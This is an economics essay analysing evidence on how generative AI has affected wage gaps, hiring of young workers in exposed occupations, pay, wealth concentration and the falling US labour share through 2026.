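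Both findings can be true at once. The table gives invented hourly wages for two occupations, on the assumption that pay rises in line with productivity.

| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New analyst | $40.00 | $48.00 | +20% |
| Experienced analyst | $60.00 | $63.00 | +5% |
| New cleaner | $15.00 | $15.30 | +2% |
| Experienced cleaner | $18.00 | $18.00 | 0% |

The experienced analyst earns 1.5 times as much as the new one before AI and 1.3 times as much afterwards. The gap between cleaners also narrows slightly. But analysts as a group go from earning 3.0 times as much as cleaners to 3.3 times as much, and the ratio of the highest wage to the lowest rises from 4.0 to 4.1. An experiment on either occupation alone would show AI reducing inequality.

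The assumption about pay is the weak point, because the experiments measured output rather than wages. If AI makes good analysis plentiful and companies don't want much more of it, analysts' pay could fall. If both analysts' pay fell by 10 per cent and the cleaners' pay stayed the same, the ratio of analysts' pay to cleaners' pay would drop from 3.0 to 2.7. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues predict a shift in this direction in *Technology and Labor Markets*. They find that technology consistently raised demand for better-paid and more educated occupations during the twentieth century, but in their model AI favours lower-paid occupations that require less education.

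Manning and Liu's team agree that AI mostly affects well-paid work but disagree about whether this is good for those workers. Manning's prediction applies to AI that assists workers, and he accepts that better AI could replace them and shift income to the owners of capital. The wage gap might then narrow while the gap between workers and shareholders widened.

### Who uses AI, and how fast it has spread

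Workers in the experiments did not have to find an AI tool and choose to use it. Outside the experiments, workers with more education are much more likely to do so. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that 25 per cent of workers in its October 2025 household survey had used generative AI for their job in the previous month. The share was 10 per cent among those with no more than a high-school education, 34 per cent among those with a bachelor's degree and 43 per cent among those with a graduate degree.

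*Highlights from the 2025 Survey of Household Economics and Decisionmaking* (Lloro, Zabek and Merry, 2026) reports that AI use ranges from 4 per cent among cleaning and maintenance workers and 7 per cent in food service to 35 per cent among managers and 56 per cent in computing and mathematics. The survey does not divide users by pay, but these differences suggest that higher-paid workers use AI more. Barr's February speech cites a study by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues that did look at income and found more use among high earners.

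Hartley and colleagues also found more use among younger people, but in the Federal Reserve's survey only 20 per cent of workers under 30 used AI, compared with 31 per cent of those aged 30 to 44. AI can't help beginners catch up if they don't use it. Bick and colleagues found large differences even among people doing the same work. The task alone explained only 11 per cent of the variation in whether people used AI for it, while the task and the individual together explained 44 per cent. Education, age, sex and race accounted for little of the difference. People who had been using AI six months earlier used it for more tasks than recent starters, even after adjusting for occupation. If the strongest workers are also the keenest users, AI could widen gaps between people in the same job, despite what the experiments found.

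*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compared how fast people adopted generative AI, the PC and the internet, starting from each technology's first mass-market product. According to the summary in *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), people adopted generative AI at work about as fast as they had the PC, and adopted it overall faster than either the PC or the internet.

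Newer figures make it less clear how AI adoption at work compares with that of the PC. In Krueger's data, about a quarter of American workers used a computer in 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, and 37 per cent did in 1989. The Federal Reserve's 25 per cent came almost three years after ChatGPT, which suggests that AI is spreading about as fast as the PC did. But Bick and colleagues found that 45 per cent of workers used generative AI at work in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT, which would put AI well ahead.

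The two surveys already gave very different results in late 2025, when the second put AI use at work at 41 per cent, according to TechInformed. The Federal Reserve asked about the previous month and told people to ignore AI answers in search results. Bick and colleagues asked only whether people used generative AI for their job. Their survey is the better comparison with the PC because they modelled the question on the government's old surveys of computer use. AI was also easier to adopt, since most office workers already had a computer to run it on.

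Although AI is widely used, fewer than half of workers in most occupations use it, and Bick and colleagues found no task for which more than 70 per cent of workers use it.

### Could AI rebuild middle-skill work?

David Autor, whose research described how computers eliminated many mid-level jobs, thinks AI could help restore them. He made the argument in *Noema* magazine in February 2024, and Manning summarises it. In the experiments on programming, writing and customer service, AI gave novices some of the abilities of experts. If it did the same across the economy, people without elite training could take on work that only highly paid specialists do now, and middle-class wages would rise.

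Suppose a clinic pays a doctor $120 an hour to adjust patients' medication and pays a nurse $45 an hour. With AI to check for dangerous drug combinations, the nurse can make most of these adjustments, and the clinic pays her $60 an hour for the added responsibility. Care becomes cheaper, and the pay gap narrows because the nurse earns more and the doctor, whose skill is now less scarce, earns less.

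Manning objects that evidence from within occupations is a poor guide to the whole economy. A new lawyer who catches up with an experienced one is already well paid, and this is little evidence of whether a receptionist could do legal work. The survey figures support his objection, since the workers Autor hopes to help are mostly those without degrees, who use AI least.

The law may also stop nurses from using AI to take over doctors' work. If only doctors may prescribe, a nurse cannot, however good her software is. Doctors have an interest in keeping such rules, which protect patients but also raise doctors' pay by limiting competition.

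Autor's outcome may also not last, because AI keeps improving. If a later system can adjust the medication on its own and only requires someone to enter the patient's details, the clinic can hire a clerk for $20 an hour instead of paying the nurse $60. Manning argues more generally that when AI makes a skill less scarce, the extra pay for that skill should shrink, and the savings may go to the owners of capital. Autor's outcome therefore requires AI that lets a nurse do a doctor's work but can't do that work without the nurse. That may describe some jobs for a long time, especially those that involve physical care or legal responsibility. It is less likely to describe work done entirely on a computer, where agents can already complete many tasks with little supervision.

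## Measured effects of AI on jobs and pay

The earliest studies of AI's effect on hiring and pay looked at machine learning, which companies used in the 2010s for tasks such as detecting fraud. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Jonathon Hazell and Pascual Restrepo, 2022) used American online job adverts from 2010 to 2018. It found that workplaces whose tasks suited AI advertised for more AI specialists and cut back hiring for other jobs, but it detected no effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and wage inequality* (2024) compared occupations in 19 countries from 2014 to 2018. It found no sign that AI had changed pay gaps between occupations, and some evidence of narrower gaps within them. The data in both studies end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

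### Young workers on American payrolls

ADP runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American employers and records each worker's age, job and base pay every month. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used these records to show that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the figures to June 2026.

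The study followed a fixed set of companies from January 2021, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorted occupations into fifths by the 2023 ratings of AI exposure. It mainly compares young workers in the two most exposed fifths with people of the same age in the other three.

| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
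| Ages 22–25, other three fifths | +10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

The more exposed occupations now employ 89 young workers for every 100 they had in November 2022, while the less exposed occupations employ 110. Since 89 is 19 per cent less than 110, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues say that employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and the number of young workers in the more exposed ones fell by 11 per cent.

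The gap has widened from 15 per cent in July 2025, by the same measure. The 2025 paper's headline figure of 16 per cent is not comparable with the 19 per cent figure because it adjusts for shocks to individual companies. Experienced workers show no similar gap, and the study finds no widespread job losses from AI.

Employers hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but those already in such jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. Companies may have found that they could manage with fewer new junior staff, though they could also have been nervous about the economy.

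The best evidence that AI is involved is that young workers' employment fell more where people used AI to automate tasks, but did not fall where they mainly used it as an assistant. Anthropic's records separate tasks that users hand over to Claude from tasks they do with its help. Where the share of automated use was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percentage points more. The effect shrank with age and was close to zero for workers in their forties. Where people mainly used AI as an assistant, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. A general downturn would not obviously produce this pattern.

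The study's main weakness is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth in the ADP payroll sample. The relative fall was 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with a margin of error running from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.1. The ADP sample overrepresents large companies and workers in exposed occupations, and it includes only companies that survived until 2026. Another researcher examined government administrative records in 2026 and found a change in the same direction as in the ADP data. But applying the 19 per cent figure to the whole country would probably overstate the change.

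### Danish workers who use AI and those who don't

An exposed occupation may lose jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. A more direct approach is to compare outcomes for the people and companies that actually use AI with outcomes for those that don't.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, did this for Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 highly exposed occupations that include accountants, journalists, software developers and office clerks. They then linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, and compared how users' and non-users' pay changed after ChatGPT's release:

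effect of AI use = change in users' pay − change in non-users' pay

Unlike Krueger's comparison of computer users with other workers, this one is not distorted if the users already earned more beforehand.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI had close to zero effect on earnings and hours up to December 2024, and they can rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent in either direction. They also found no effect among daily users, among people who said AI saved them a lot of time, or in any of the 11 occupations. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks.

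AI users were more likely to change occupation, often moving into IT support or office work. On average, they worked more in a new occupation than non-users did, by about 4 per cent of a full-time job. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. If AI caused all of these moves and the extra growth, it would have raised users' average earnings by about 0.04 × 12, or 0.5 per cent, which is too little for the study to detect. The true effect is probably smaller, because people who change jobs often get a raise anyway.

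Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment of early-career workers has fallen in exposed occupations in Denmark, as it has in the United States. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged AI use than at those that didn't, even where employers paid for AI tools and training. If AI had replaced these workers, one would expect larger losses at the companies using it.

This result may not capture AI's full effect. Even at workplaces that did not promote chatbots, about 40 per cent of workers had used them on the job, so the two groups of workplaces differ less than their policies suggest. A company without AI may also stop hiring because it expects to adopt AI soon or is losing customers to a rival that already uses it, and a comparison between companies would miss losses that both share. The records stop in 2024, when most people were using chatbots rather than agents that can complete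 a whole assignment.

I think the Danish result is the strongest evidence against the view that AI explains the fall in hiring of young people up to 2024. It is weaker evidence about 2025 and 2026, when the American gap kept widening.

### France, Sweden and Canada

France's central bank and the business school HEC Paris found a similar mix of results in more recent data. They used administrative records of hiring and departures in more than 1,500 occupations from January 2019 to March 2026, and used a language model to estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could do. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the main figures for workers aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts.

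| Change since November 2022 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Contract endings | −23% | −6% |

The hiring gap is almost 21 percentage points, or about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations. The gap shrinks with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

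But the fall in departures (second row) largely offsets the fall in hiring (first row). If both kinds of occupation used to have 100 hires and 100 departures a year, the exposed ones now have 72 hires and 77 departures, so they lose 5 workers a year. The others have 92.5 hires and 94 departures, so they lose 1.5. The gap in employment is therefore much smaller than the gap in hiring. Part of the fall in hiring may result from the fall in departures, since companies have fewer posts to fill when fewer people leave.

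The Banque de France's *Generative AI* also finds no significant difference in total employment between companies that report intensive AI use and other companies. As in Denmark, the change appears in comparisons between occupations but not between employers. The hiring figures cover only permanent contracts, so they would not show whether employers had hired young people on temporary contracts instead.

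Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) attributes part of young people's difficulty in finding work in Sweden to generative AI, with the clearest decline among software developers and customer service staff. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, notes similar findings for Britain.

Canada is the exception, as Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics in November 2026. This suggests a cause affecting young people generally, although AI could still have added to the fall in some occupations.

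France's finance ministry concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) that existing studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and companies' use of AI remains modest.

### The missing white-collar jobs

Other researchers have tried to measure the shortfall for office workers of every age. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. The report estimates that the United States would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. It has 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy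 has added 4.4 million jobs.

The report attributes the shortfall in workers to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job adverts was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed across the wider economy.

This estimate assumes that white-collar employment would otherwise have followed its past trend, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. The shortfall of 1.5 million is about 4.5 per cent of the expected total. If growth had slowed by just two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019 for reasons other than AI, that would explain the whole shortfall. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The figure measures how weak white-collar hiring has been, and AI could account for anything from most of that weakness to very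 little of it.

The national figures also seem to conflict with the ADP payroll data, in which employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 4 per cent. The two sources define exposed jobs differently. Companies that survived for five years, like those in the ADP data, also tend to grow faster than the rest of the economy, so the payroll figures are likely to look better.

### Testing the rival explanations

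The American slowdown began around the same time as several other changes. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested whether some of these changes explained the slowdown by comparing otherwise similar occupations with different AI exposure. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026. It covers companies that had been in the data since 2018.

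| Adjusting for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

The second row of the table suggests that rising interest rates don't explain the result. Economists at Google blamed them when the first version of the study came out, according to Fortune (2026), and the Federal Reserve had begun raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. But construction and other occupations that suffer most from high rates tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 increases hurt software and finance companies.

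#### Over-hiring in 2021 and 2022

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards, and a 2022 tax change made software development more expensive. Neither seems to explain the gap, which hardly changes when the technology industry is left out.

Over-hiring also happened outside technology. Young workers in exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to those in the least exposed ones between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because the lockdowns eliminated fewer office jobs. They have since lost about 30 points. About 13 of those points had reversed the earlier gain by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues argue that the reversal of a hiring boom should have stopped at the old level, which is a good argument against over-hiring as the whole explanation.

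The same figures also complicate the AI explanation. From mid-2020 to November 2022, the exposed group lost an average of more than 5 points a year. Since then it has lost slightly less than 5 a year, so the decline continued after ChatGPT's release but did not speed up. AI may have become the cause just as the reversal of the boom ended, or some slower change may have caused the decline in both periods.

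#### Tariffs and uncertainty

In *A New K in America*, Krugman puts much of the blame for weak hiring on President Trump. He argues that companies are reluctant to hire when tariffs keep changing and a court or the president might reverse them at any time. A weak job market hurts low-paid workers most, so in late 2024 wages began to grow faster for the well-paid than for the low-paid.

Tariffs could plausibly explain the general freeze in the job market in 2025 and the fall in real pay at the bottom that year. AI is an unlikely direct cause of that fall in pay, because cleaners and kitchen staff have little exposure to it. But tariffs can't explain why young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell behind. Most of the gap in the payroll data had opened by 2024, and tariffs mainly affect companies that make or import goods. Young workers in exposed occupations also fell behind in France and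 Denmark, under different governments.

#### A general hiring slowdown

When employers everywhere hire less, young people suffer first because they don't yet have jobs to keep. A general slowdown can therefore look like an effect of AI. Suppose all employers cut hiring by a fifth for four years and nobody quits. In an occupation that people enter after university, at 22 or later, all the workers aged 22 to 25 at the end were hired during the cut, so there are a fifth fewer of them. In an occupation where half of that age group started before the cut, at 18 to 21, there are only a tenth fewer. The first kind of occupation is more likely to be exposed to AI, so employment of young workers in exposed occupations would appear to fall about 11 per cent behind even if AI had no effect.

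Brynjolfsson and his colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree. They also find one among 18- to 21-year-olds, although the numbers for that group are small and erratic. This is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't show how much of the 19 per cent a slowdown could explain.

INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States, while the industry's output has risen. If weak demand were the only cause, output should have fallen too. Companies that hired too many programmers in 2021 could also produce more with fewer of them for a while, but that explanation becomes less convincing each year.

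#### Remote work and education

Young people may learn less when their colleagues work from home, which would make employers less keen to hire them. Remote work accounts for only a small part of the gap in the payroll data, but Lambert and Schindler found that it accounted for much more in online professional profiles and job adverts. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues applied a similar method to their own records and still found an effect of AI exposure, so the disagreement seems to come from the data.

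Adjusting for education makes the most difference. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the estimate, and with all three adjustments together, chance could explain what remains. The smaller estimate is right if employers are avoiding recent graduates because the pandemic damaged their education. But if AI is good at exactly what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger estimate is better.

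Among occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have a degree, employment of young people grew in those least exposed to AI and fell in those most exposed. Changes at universities do not explain the fall among receptionists and office clerks. So I think AI has probably reduced hiring of young Americans in the occupations where it can do most of the work, but attributing half or less of the 19 per cent to it is safer than attributing all of it. Given the weaker national data, the effect on the country could be smaller still.

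### What has happened to pay

Pay has changed much less than employment. In the ADP records, base pay moved similarly in occupations more and less exposed to AI, for workers of every age.

Average pay can rise when a company stops hiring beginners, even if nobody gets a raise. If a team has two people on $100,000 and two on $60,000, its average salary is $80,000. If one of the juniors leaves and isn't replaced, the average becomes about $87,000. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real pay grew a little more slowly in occupations exposed to AI. Among young new hires, starting pay showed no clear relationship with exposure, and among older ones it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. These differences are small compared with the gap in employment.

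Employers rarely cut salaries, so a fall in demand for junior staff may show up in hiring first and in pay years later. Or AI may have raised pay in some jobs and lowered it in others, depending on which tasks it took over.

Base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid occupations exposed to AI, such as software and finance. If AI had raised senior engineers' pay mainly through share awards, neither their base pay nor the usual hourly wage statistics would properly show the increase.

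*The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* is the only study to find a measurable effect on relative pay. It attributes a third of the recent fall in the premium to AI, which amounts to about 1.7 per cent of graduates' relative pay. This effect narrows the pay gap between graduates and non-graduates, and is roughly the size that Humlum and Vestergaard could not rule out.

Unemployment figures also suggest that graduates have lost some of their advantage. The Burning Glass Institute found that the unemployment gap between workers with and without a degree had shrunk, according to *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026).

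### From jobs to the wage gap

The pay gap between graduates and other workers can shrink without inequality falling. Suppose a town has two experienced graduates earning $60 an hour, two young graduates earning $35, and six people without degrees earning $20. AI then eliminates the young graduates' jobs, and they go to work in a shop for $18.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay of graduates | $47.50 | $39.00 |
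| Average pay of other workers | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Graduates' pay relative to others' | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Share of all pay going to the top two | 39% | 43% |

The college premium has fallen, yet pay has become more concentrated at the top. If the young graduates had found no work, wage statistics would have excluded them, and their lost pay would appear only in household income figures.

Neither the payroll study nor the Danish one estimates AI's effect on the 90/50 or 90/10 wage ratio, but their results allow a rough calculation, starting with the number of jobs involved. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. For every 100 young workers those occupations had then, they now have 89, and they would have 110 if they had kept pace with the others. The shortfall is therefore at most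 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21, or 1.2 per cent of the sample.

Removing or moving 1.2 per cent of workers shifts the percentiles slightly. The American wage ratios imply that pay rises by about 2 per cent per percentile near the median and by about 7 per cent per percentile just above the 90th. If the missing workers would all have earned between the median and the 90th percentile, the median is now about 1.2 per cent lower than it would have been and the 90th-percentile wage about 0.8 per cent higher. The table shows what this and other assumptions would mean for the 90/50 ratio, which was 2.51 in 2025.

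| Evidence | Assumption | AI's contribution to the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll gap | The missing workers would have earned between the median and the 90th percentile, and have no job | +0.05 |
| Payroll gap | The same workers now have jobs paying less than the median | +0.06 |
| Payroll gap | The missing workers would have earned less than the median, and have no job | −0.01 |
| Payroll gap cut to a sixth, as in the census survey | As in the first row | +0.01 |
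| Danish limit of 2 per cent on users' pay | Everyone near the 90th percentile uses AI and nobody near the median does | −0.05 to +0.05 |
| Fall in the college premium due to AI | The 90th-percentile worker is a graduate and the median worker is not | −0.04 |

The first three rows treat the whole payroll gap as an effect of AI, which overstates AI's role. They also show that the effect can go either way, because the payroll study finds losses both among young software developers, who earn more than the median worker, and among young receptionists and customer service staff, many of whom earn less.

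On this evidence, AI has probably changed the 90/50 ratio by less than 0.1 in either direction, and there is no good reason to think one direction more likely. By comparison, the ratio has risen by 0.52 since 1979. AI may have had a larger effect since 2022, because the Danish records end in 2024 and all of these comparisons would miss a change that affected users and non-users alike. But the ratio has hardly moved since 2019, so if AI had a large effect, something else of about the same size must have cancelled it out.

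AI's effect on the 90/10 ratio is harder to estimate because none of these studies measured what happens to low-paid workers when displaced office workers compete for their jobs. If all the missing young workers had taken jobs paying less than the 10th percentile, the wage at that percentile would be about 1.7 per cent lower and the ratio, which was 4.43 in 2025, would be about 0.07 higher. Even under this extreme assumption, the increase is much smaller than the ratio's fall of 0.32 since 2019.

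These ratios describe people of all ages at one moment, so the loss of junior jobs may show up in them late. Most people reach their highest pay in middle age, after years of practice. The Burning Glass report warns that young workers may miss the experience they need to advance. If that happens on a large scale, people now in their thirties and forties will face fewer qualified competitors in the 2030s, and their pay could pull away from the median even if AI never improves.

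## AI profits, share prices and the labour share since 2022

AI could widen the gap between rich and poor without changing anyone's pay, by making shareholders richer. Suppose a company's shares are worth $200 billion, and investors bid them up to $300 billion because they come to believe that AI will double its profits. A household that owned $2 million of the shares gains $1 million, one that owned $2,000 gains $1,000, and one that owned none gains nothing. The company's staff do the same work for the same wages, so the 90/50 and 90/10 ratios do not change.

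### Who gains when AI shares rise

In 2025, the richest 1 per cent of US households owned about half of all household-owned shares and investment funds, and the richest tenth owned nearly nine-tenths, according to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts. The bottom half owned about 1 per cent. These figures exclude workplace pensions, which spread share ownership somewhat more widely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor*, reports Goldman Sachs's view that, across the economy, owning capital pays well but most Americans own too little of it to benefit.

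Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan Asset Management calculated in September 2025 that, since ChatGPT's release, AI-related companies had accounted for about 75 per cent of the returns on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. The figure overstates AI's effect, because Microsoft and Amazon would have grown without it.

Oxford Economics tried to isolate that effect. According to Pringle, its chief executive, Innes McFee, said in January 2026 that AI had raised American household wealth by more than 7 per cent and that most of the gain had gone to people with high incomes. Households then owned around $170 trillion, so AI accounted for about $11 trillion of it.

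The estimate can be turned into a rough figure for the wealth gap:

AI's contribution to a group's wealth share = AI's part of total wealth × (group's share of the AI gain − group's wealth share without AI)

After a 7 per cent increase, AI accounts for about 6.5 per cent of the new total. The top 1 per cent held 31.7 per cent of all wealth in early 2026. The table shows the share they would have held without AI if they received half of the gain, in line with their direct shareholdings, or 40 per cent of it, to allow for pensions.

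| Top 1 per cent's share of the AI gain | Their wealth share without AI | Actual share | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.4% | 31.7% | +1.3 points |
| 40% | 31.1% | 31.7% | +0.6 points |

The top 1 per cent's share of wealth has risen by about 9 points since 1989, and AI explains at most a seventh of that rise. But the share had stopped growing for several years before AI took off, and it rose by only 0.9 points between 2024 and early 2026. AI could account for most or all of that recent increase, although some of its effect on share prices came before 2024. There is therefore a reasonable case that AI restarted the divergence in wealth.

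The economist Dean Baker told Graham and Janis (2026) that AI was "absolutely" creating inequality through a stock bubble, though he expects the gains to vanish. He doubts that AI will cause mass unemployment, and compares it with the internet, which put many small retailers out of business but left plenty of others.

### Do the rich now do half the spending?

People who feel richer spend more, which economists call the wealth effect. If households spend 3 cents a year of each extra dollar of wealth, a common assumption, the $11 trillion gain adds about $330 billion to annual spending, or around 1.5 per cent of the total. The true figure may be lower, since most of the gain went to rich people, who tend to spend less of each extra dollar.

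The best-known evidence that spending has become K-shaped comes from Mark Zandi, chief economist at the research firm Moody's Analytics. He estimated that the highest-earning tenth of households accounted for about 49 per cent of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, the highest share since his data began in 1989. Pringle cites Zandi's view that the "well-to-do" were driving the economy almost alone.

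Zandi estimated this spending by subtracting each group's saving from its income. He worked out the saving from Federal Reserve data on what each group owns, so any error in saving becomes an error in spending. If a household has $400,000 after tax and saves $150,000, but the method puts its saving at $100,000, its estimated spending is $300,000 instead of $250,000. Such errors are most likely for the rich, because it is hard to tell how much of the growth in their wealth is new saving and how much comes from rising share prices.

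Critics of the 49 per cent estimate cite the government's Consumer Expenditure Survey. In it, the top fifth of households accounts for about 39 per cent of spending, so the top tenth must account for far less than half. But the survey misses much of what rich people spend, so the top tenth's true share probably lies between the two estimates. The claim that share prices now matter more to total spending is safer than the 49 per cent figure.

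### Two record lows for workers' pay

While share prices rose, workers' share of income fell to a record low on two official measures. In the nonfarm business sector, it fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Across the whole economy, pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

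The difference between 52.8 and 49.6 is a poor guide to what happened between the two quarters, because the measures cover different things. The bureau's measure leaves out government, non-profit organisations, farms and homes, and counts part of what self-employed people earn as labour income. The measure based on gross domestic income includes every sector but counts only employees' pay as labour income. The table breaks down the income of an invented economy, 100 in total, to show how the same economy can produce both figures.

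| | Total income | Employees' pay | Self-employed people's pay for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonfarm business | 75 | 36 | 3.6 |
| Government and non-profits | 16 | 13.6 | – |
| Housing | 9 | 0 | – |
| Whole economy | 100 | 49.6 | 3.6 |

The bureau would divide 39.6 by 75 and get 52.8 per cent. Dividing all employees' pay by all income gives 49.6 per cent. Housing lowers the second figure because it produces rent, including the rent homeowners in effect pay themselves, and hardly any wages, while government raises it because it makes no profit.

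The labour share can fall without pay falling. International Business Times explains that profits have been growing much faster than compensation, and reports that domestic pre-tax profits rose 23.4 per cent in the third quarter. But hourly compensation fell 0.1 per cent after inflation over the year to the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

### When the labour share fell

AI arrived too late to explain most of the fall in the labour share. The share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to drop in 2001, Barr said in a November speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

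| | Labour share, nonfarm business |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| 2013 | about 56% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 53.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

The figures for 2000 and early 2026 come from *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026), and the figure for late 2025 comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The labour share has fallen 11 points since 2000, but about 8 of those points were lost by 2013, so generative AI could have contributed to at most the last three.

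Some of the earlier fall in the labour share also came from business owners reporting their earnings from work as profit. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* describes work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who attribute this change in reporting to tax changes and find most of it in a few skilled-service industries. It would explain the fall since 2022 only if more owners had switched to reporting their earnings as profit in those years.

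Economists at the New York Fed (2026) compared the labour share in the years after the pandemic with its path in earlier business cycles. The share usually jumps in a recession, when companies' income falls faster than their wage bills, and then slips back. The economists found that it had behaved much as before, and that shifts between industries had contributed about as much as they used to. If AI companies' growth were the main cause of the fall, the shift towards industries that pay out little in wages would probably have been unusually large.

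One of the economists, Richard Audoly, told S&P Global (2026) that the labour share seemed to be falling in all industries. A decline that broad is hard to attribute to AI profits, which are concentrated in chips, software and cloud computing. AI could lower the share everywhere if companies in every industry used it to cut staff, but few used it that intensively. The comparison came out in June, before the government published the second-quarter figures, which showed a sharp fall.

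Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, found another sign of a cause that predates ChatGPT. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports his finding that the rate of return on capital in non-financial companies is high by historical standards but stepped up around the pandemic, which began more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

### What productivity and prices did

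The labour share depends on whether pay keeps up with productivity and prices:

growth in labour share ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in productivity − growth in output prices

If AI let each worker produce much more while pay stood still, productivity would rise and the labour share would fall. Batten reports in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* that productivity growth sped up at the beginning of 2023 and averaged 2.7 per cent a year up to the third quarter of 2025. The speed-up began soon after ChatGPT's release, but hardly any company could have reorganised its work around a chatbot within a few months.

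Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far and that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has older causes. They note that most companies still use AI lightly or not at all. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, reports that Goldman Sachs found productivity gains of about 30 per cent in two particular uses of AI but no meaningful link across the economy. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Morgan Stanley called the cause of the pickup an open question and suggested that the pickup might be cyclical or left over from the pandemic, when companies learned to make more with less.

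Daco's explanation is close to theirs. Roytburg reports that Daco credits a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending, and cost control after companies hired too many people. Daco says, "Productivity growth protects margins, not income." Profit margins reached a record 14.9 per cent of GDP in the second quarter of 2026.

Productivity growth from all sources, including AI, explains little of that quarter's fall in the labour share. The share dropped from 53.7 to 52.8 per cent, a fall of 1.7 per cent in three months. Hourly pay rose by about 0.7 per cent and productivity by less than 0.4 per cent, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' published annual rates. These figures imply that the prices companies received rose by about 2 per cent, faster than pay, unless later revisions to the data account for some of the drop. An oil shock was pushing up prices that spring.

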